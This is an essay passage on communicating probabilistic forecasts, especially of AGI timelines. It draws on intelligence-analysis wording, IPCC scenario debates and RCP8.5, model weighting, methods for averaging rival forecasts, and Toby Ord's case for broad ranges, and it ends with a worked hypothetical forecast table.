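In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, they gave figures ranging from 20% to 80%.

In a 1960s survey, 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers mostly agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant, but not on "possible" or many verb forms. Public statements about AI often use "could" and "may". When Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, they could not tell whether that meant a 10% or a 70% chance.

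A defined scale helps only readers who know the definitions. Michael Mastrandrea told Marketplace (2013) that without a defined scale, people give very different answers about what "likely" means. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* criticises an IPCC summary for policymakers for using the terms without printing any numbers beside them.

In a 2014 study of 24 countries, David Budescu and colleagues tested the effect of adding numbers to terms such as "very likely". People read sentences from IPCC reports and estimated the probabilities the authors meant. Their answers were too close to 50%, so they underestimated the probability meant by "very likely" and overestimated the one meant by "very unlikely". When the sentences also included the numerical range, people's estimates were closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between the terms. This held across the languages in the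 study.

Forecasters who express probabilities in words should therefore print the range each word stands for every time, and those who have a particular number in mind should give it. A former analyst writing in The Cipher Brief wants to replace ICD 203's seven bands with four because analysts would find four easier to use. They probably would, but wider bands lose information. ICD 203's "unlikely" already covers both 21% and 44%, although the odds at 44% are about three times the odds at 21%.

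Framing can still affect how readers interpret a numerical probability. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both. For AGI, that would mean writing "a 30% chance by 2030, and a 70% chance that it takes longer or never happens".

### Whether scenarios should have probabilities at all

In 2000, the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions in the 21st century and declined to say how likely any of them was. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* the following year that people need probabilities to decide how much to spend on avoiding or preparing for climate change. If experts don't provide them, he warned, people who know less will make up their own.

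One easy way to make up probabilities is to treat every scenario as equally likely. Suppose two of four scenarios lead to dangerous warming, which suggests a 50% chance. Splitting one of the dangerous scenarios into two versions would make it three of five and raise the apparent chance to 60%, although nobody has learned anything about the climate.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, replied in *Nature* that probabilities from the natural sciences don't carry over to social systems. Emissions depend on population, technology and politics, and nobody can rerun the century to count how often each path occurs. They feared that made-up expert probabilities would hide how uncertain the future is.

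The case against assigning probabilities to scenarios is strongest when the people reading them will also decide what happens. If a government asks how likely high emissions are, the answer depends partly on what that government does next, so an expert who replies "20%" has had to guess its decision.

Conditional forecasts solve part of this problem, because the expert can give a separate probability under each policy. The AI Futures Project similarly bases its forecast on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Such forecasts are useful to someone deciding whether to slow AI down, but less so to an official in London, who has no control over what Washington and Beijing decide and so needs to know how likely each decision is.

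#### The high-emissions pathway

Climate researchers had a similar argument about RCP8.5, a high-emissions pathway published in 2011. The number stands for 8.5 watts of extra heating per square metre in 2100. Its developers took it from the high end of existing scenarios without climate policy and gave it no probability. Many later studies called it "business as usual", which made it sound like the expected future.

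In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that it was misleading to call RCP8.5, a high-emissions climate pathway, "business as usual". The pathway needed about a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century, which was becoming less plausible as clean energy got cheaper.

Christopher Schwalm and two colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year by showing that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 had stayed within about 1% of it. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on uncertain estimates of emissions from land use. RCP8.5's defenders also argued that the scenario was useful even without the match, because lower emissions could cause just as much warming if the climate reacted more strongly than expected, and someone who builds sea walls needs to know about bad cases.

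That is a good reason to study RCP8.5, but it doesn't make the pathway the expected outcome. Even a rough probability would have made that mistake less likely. Newspapers similarly mistook the most likely year in AI 2027 for its authors' median estimate.

#### Planning without a precise probability

Sarma and colleagues take a position closer to Grübler and Nakicenovic's. They advise governments to use AGI forecasts to structure their planning, as defence planners do with a possible crisis over Taiwan, rather than fit their plans to one estimated date. They also point out that officials can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a policy would change that chance. More useful forecasts would compare how AI develops under different investment or diplomatic decisions.

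This advice works well for cheap preparations. But no government can prepare fully for everything, and calling a scenario "plausible" is already a rough judgement of its probability. A simple rule shows when a better estimate is needed. If a measure costs C and would prevent a loss of L in the scenario, it pays for itself on average when the scenario's probability is above

C / L.

Suppose a security measure costs $20 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if AGI arrived by 2030. It is worth buying if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above 2%, so someone who puts that chance at 20% and someone who puts it at 50% should both buy it. If it cost $300 million, the threshold would be 30%, and only the second person should buy it. Officials can often do without a precise probability, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, but for expensive decisions Schneider was right that someone will have to use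 a number. It is better if that number is public and comes from people who have studied the question.

### Allowing for a wrong model

A model's probability is only as good as the model. One way to allow for error is to give the model a weight w and the rest of the weight to an alternative:

final probability = w × model's probability + (1 − w) × alternative's probability.

In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project thought the project's model was too confident, even with his own settings. The model gave an automated coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He lowered these chances to 60% and 80%. He mentioned rough input data and problems nobody had thought of, but chose the new figures by judgement.

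As an illustration, which is not how Halstead did it, suppose someone gives the model 75% of the weight. The other 25% goes to an alternative in which an automated coder has a 30% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2035. Counting "nearly 90%" as 90%, the results are

0.75 × 70% + 0.25 × 30% = 60%

0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 50% = 80%.

Other weights and alternatives lead to the same two numbers:

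| Weight on the model | Alternative's chance by 2030 | Alternative's chance by 2035 | Final probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 86% (six sevenths) | 0% | 20% | 60% and 80% |
| 75% | 30% | 50% | 60% and 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 70% | 60% and 80% |

Readers can't tell from the final figures alone whether the forecaster trusts the model but fears one very different future, or only half trusts it and has a milder alternative in mind. Forecasters should publish the model's result, the weight they gave it and the alternative they considered, along with the final probability.

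Halstead was more explicit about the next stage, in which AI goes from automating coding to matching top experts at virtually all cognitive work. The model leaves out some things that would speed this stage up, such as AI that helps to design and build chips, so he capped its length at two, five or ten years in three quarters of the simulations. The model may also leave out unknown delays, so he separately gave each simulation a 25% chance of a minimum length of six months. Readers who disagree with these assumptions can change them.

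Forecasters often correct only for delays, but a model can be wrong in either direction. METR's findings about Anthropic, for example, pointed to faster progress than the AI Futures Project had expected. Suppose a model gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and 90% by 2035. A forecaster gives that model 70% of the weight and splits the rest equally between a slow alternative (2% and 40%) and a fast one (50% and 98%). The 2027 probability rises from 10% to 15%, and the 2035 probability falls from 90% to 84%.

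Choosing the weight is the hard part because no model of AGI has a tested record. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that experts tend to underestimate errors from not fully understanding a system, and recommend looking at how earlier estimates changed. Corrections to the AI Futures Project's first model moved one median by 27 months, so anyone using a similar model should allow for errors of at least two years.

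### Combining rival forecasts

The same reasoning applies when forecasters disagree, as Kokotajlo and Erdil do about an intelligence explosion before 2029. Their probabilities, rounded to 50% and 20%, have a simple average of 35%.

Another method is to average the odds geometrically, by multiplying them and taking the square root. The odds are 1 (50 to 50) and 0.25 (20 to 80), so the combined odds are

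√(1 × 0.25) = 0.5,

or 1 to 2, which is a probability of 33%.

The choice of averaging method makes little difference here, but it makes a large difference when one of the probabilities is tiny. In the Forecasting Research Institute's debate on existential catastrophe from AI, the concerned group's median was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The simple average is 10%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 1.7%.

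The simple average makes sense if one of the forecasters has the right view and nobody knows which. It is the model-and-alternative calculation with equal weights. The geometric mean has the advantage of staying consistent when new evidence arrives. Suppose both forecasters see a result with a likelihood ratio of 4. The 50% becomes 80% and the 20% becomes 50%, and the geometric mean of the new odds is 67%. Updating the combined 33% directly also gives 67%. With simple averages, updating first gives 65% and averaging first gives 68%. But with the geometric mean, one forecaster who says 0% brings the combined probability down to 0%, whatever the others say.

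Neither method shows whether forecasters agree or are far apart. Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts average 35%, as would those of two people who both say 35%. But Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about how the automation of AI research will go, and someone who sees only the average won't know that evidence about this could change it a lot. Sarma and colleagues argue that decision-makers need to know whether experts disagree about facts, theories or values more than they need a consensus figure.

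Averaging dates can be worse than averaging probabilities. Suppose one forecaster is sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2031, and another is sure it will arrive between 2043 and 2047. The average of their median dates is 2037, a year both rule out. It is better to average their probabilities for each year, which gives two separate peaks.

A combined forecast is also more informative if its contributors haven't already converged. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest that members of a group write down their own estimates before discussing them, because groups tend to settle on one view and become overconfident in it. Similarly, Ryan Greenblatt usually states probabilities close to his own view, before adjusting for what other experts think, so that people don't defer to one another in a circle.

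### Ord's case for broad ranges

Toby Ord thinks nearly everyone should give a wide range of dates. In Forethought, he argues that many well-informed people disagree about AI timelines, with evidence and experience from different fields that no one person can fully judge. To defend a narrow range, a forecaster would have to think it very unlikely that any of these equally capable people sees the matter more clearly. Ord adds that many experts have wide ranges themselves. He would be fairly happy with a simple mixture of the distributions that Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Erdil published in 2023, which already overlapped a good deal.

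He also warns against using uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing. If a mayor hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, the 80% chance that it won't is no reason to carry on as normal. Waiting for the uncertainty to go away won't work either, because it will probably last until transformative AI is nearly here.

On the other hand, slow projects can be worthwhile despite a real chance of early AI. Ord estimates that a new book needs about five years to have an effect, and gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of coming first, so the book loses only about a fifth of its expected value. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), recorded in July before METR published its findings about Anthropic, Ord's median date for transformative AI was still 2038, though he couldn't rule out its arrival within nine months.

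One objection is that Ord defines transformative AI too loosely. His examples include AI that could take over the world, AI that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that has doubled the pace of technological progress. A reader in the online discussion of Forethought's essay thought that these could plausibly happen years apart and would need three separate forecasts. Ord has replied elsewhere that he knows of no sharper definition that would serve his purpose of estimating how long people have left to influence the outcome. That is a fair reason to use a loose definition, but part of his range then reflects uncertainty about what counts as transformative AI.

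This also weakens his argument from disagreement, because treating the whole spread of published dates as disagreement about one event makes the range too wide.

Greenblatt accepts many of Ord's points but thinks most people should still focus on short timelines. He thinks there is a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated in under two and a half years and a 50% chance in under five, and other experts' views don't change his estimates much. He expects work aimed at short timelines to achieve more than work aimed at longer ones, because fewer people are doing it, the risks are higher and the world will have changed less by the time AI research is automated.

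Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, gives some reasons to doubt this. It estimates that a future without an AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if AI research is fully automated by 2035 rather than 2027. At 50%, reducing takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case does as much good as reducing it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case. Researchers who can start work immediately may well manage the larger reduction, but people who fund new projects probably need more time.

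In his interview with Wiblin, Ord says that different people should specialise in different time horizons. He and Greenblatt could agree on every probability and still disagree about this, because it concerns what to do with a forecast.

A more serious objection for forecasters is that a range leaves out probabilities that people need. Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years does not show how the probability is spread between its end points. One person with this interval could put the chance of transformative AI by 2035 at 15%, and another could put it at 45%. One critic of imprecise timelines says that some funders have refused to support slow research because they expect AGI to arrive first. For these funders, it matters a lot whether the chance of AGI within 20 years is 40% or 90%.

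Ord is right that giving a single year misleads people, and his volcano example shows why early dates deserve attention even when later ones are more likely. But a forecaster who gives a broad range should also give a median and the probability of arrival by one or two important deadlines. Otherwise, an official may conclude that experts know nothing, even though a 10% chance of arrival within three years is already a strong claim.

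### A worked statement

A hypothetical forecaster publishes a scenario at the end of November 2026. In it, an American company is the first to automate its own AI research, its AI can do nearly all remote work by the end of 2030, and the company starts selling the system within six months. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Part of the statement | What the forecaster writes |
|---|---|
| Event | AI can do at least 95% of a fixed list of 200 remote occupations as well as the median professional, and more cheaply. Judges in a public test compare the work without knowing who or what did it. |
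| Condition | No government or group of leading companies deliberately holds AI back for more than six months. This has a 70% chance of being true. |
| Main claim | The event happens by the end of 2030. The chance is 31% if the condition holds, 11% if it doesn't, and 25% overall. |
| Whole story | 5% overall. |
| Dates, if the condition holds | 10% by autumn 2028, 50% by the end of 2034 and 90% by 2070. |
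| Most likely single year, if the condition holds | 2029, with a 10% chance. This is the mode, and the event will probably happen later. |
| Confidence | Low. The trends cover only a few years, experts disagree, and nobody has tested the method on events like this one. |
| What would change the forecast | A test at the end of 2027 of month-long tasks that need judgement. If AI matches professionals, the 31% rises to 55%. If it doesn't, the 31% falls to 19%. |

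The overall chance of the main claim is 0.7 × 31% + 0.3 × 11%, or 25%. The whole story requires that there be no slowdown, which has a 70% chance, and that the main claim then come true, which has a 31% chance. If both happen, the forecaster gives a 60% chance that an American company automates its research first, and a 40% chance that the company then sells the system within six months. The chance of the whole story is therefore 0.7 × 31% × 60% × 40%, or about 5%.

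The forecaster should also show how they calculated the 31%. Here, it is a weighted average that gives three quarters of the weight to a model's estimate of 36% and one quarter to an estimate of 16% from an alternative with slower progress.

The last row is consistent with the others only if the forecaster thinks AI has a one in three chance of passing the 2027 test, since a third of 55% plus two thirds of 19% is 31%.

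Few newspapers would print the whole table, so the forecaster should also supply a short version: "There is about a 25% chance that AI will be able to do nearly all remote work by the end of 2030. The evidence for this estimate is weak." This version leaves out 2029 because most people would take a single year as a prediction.
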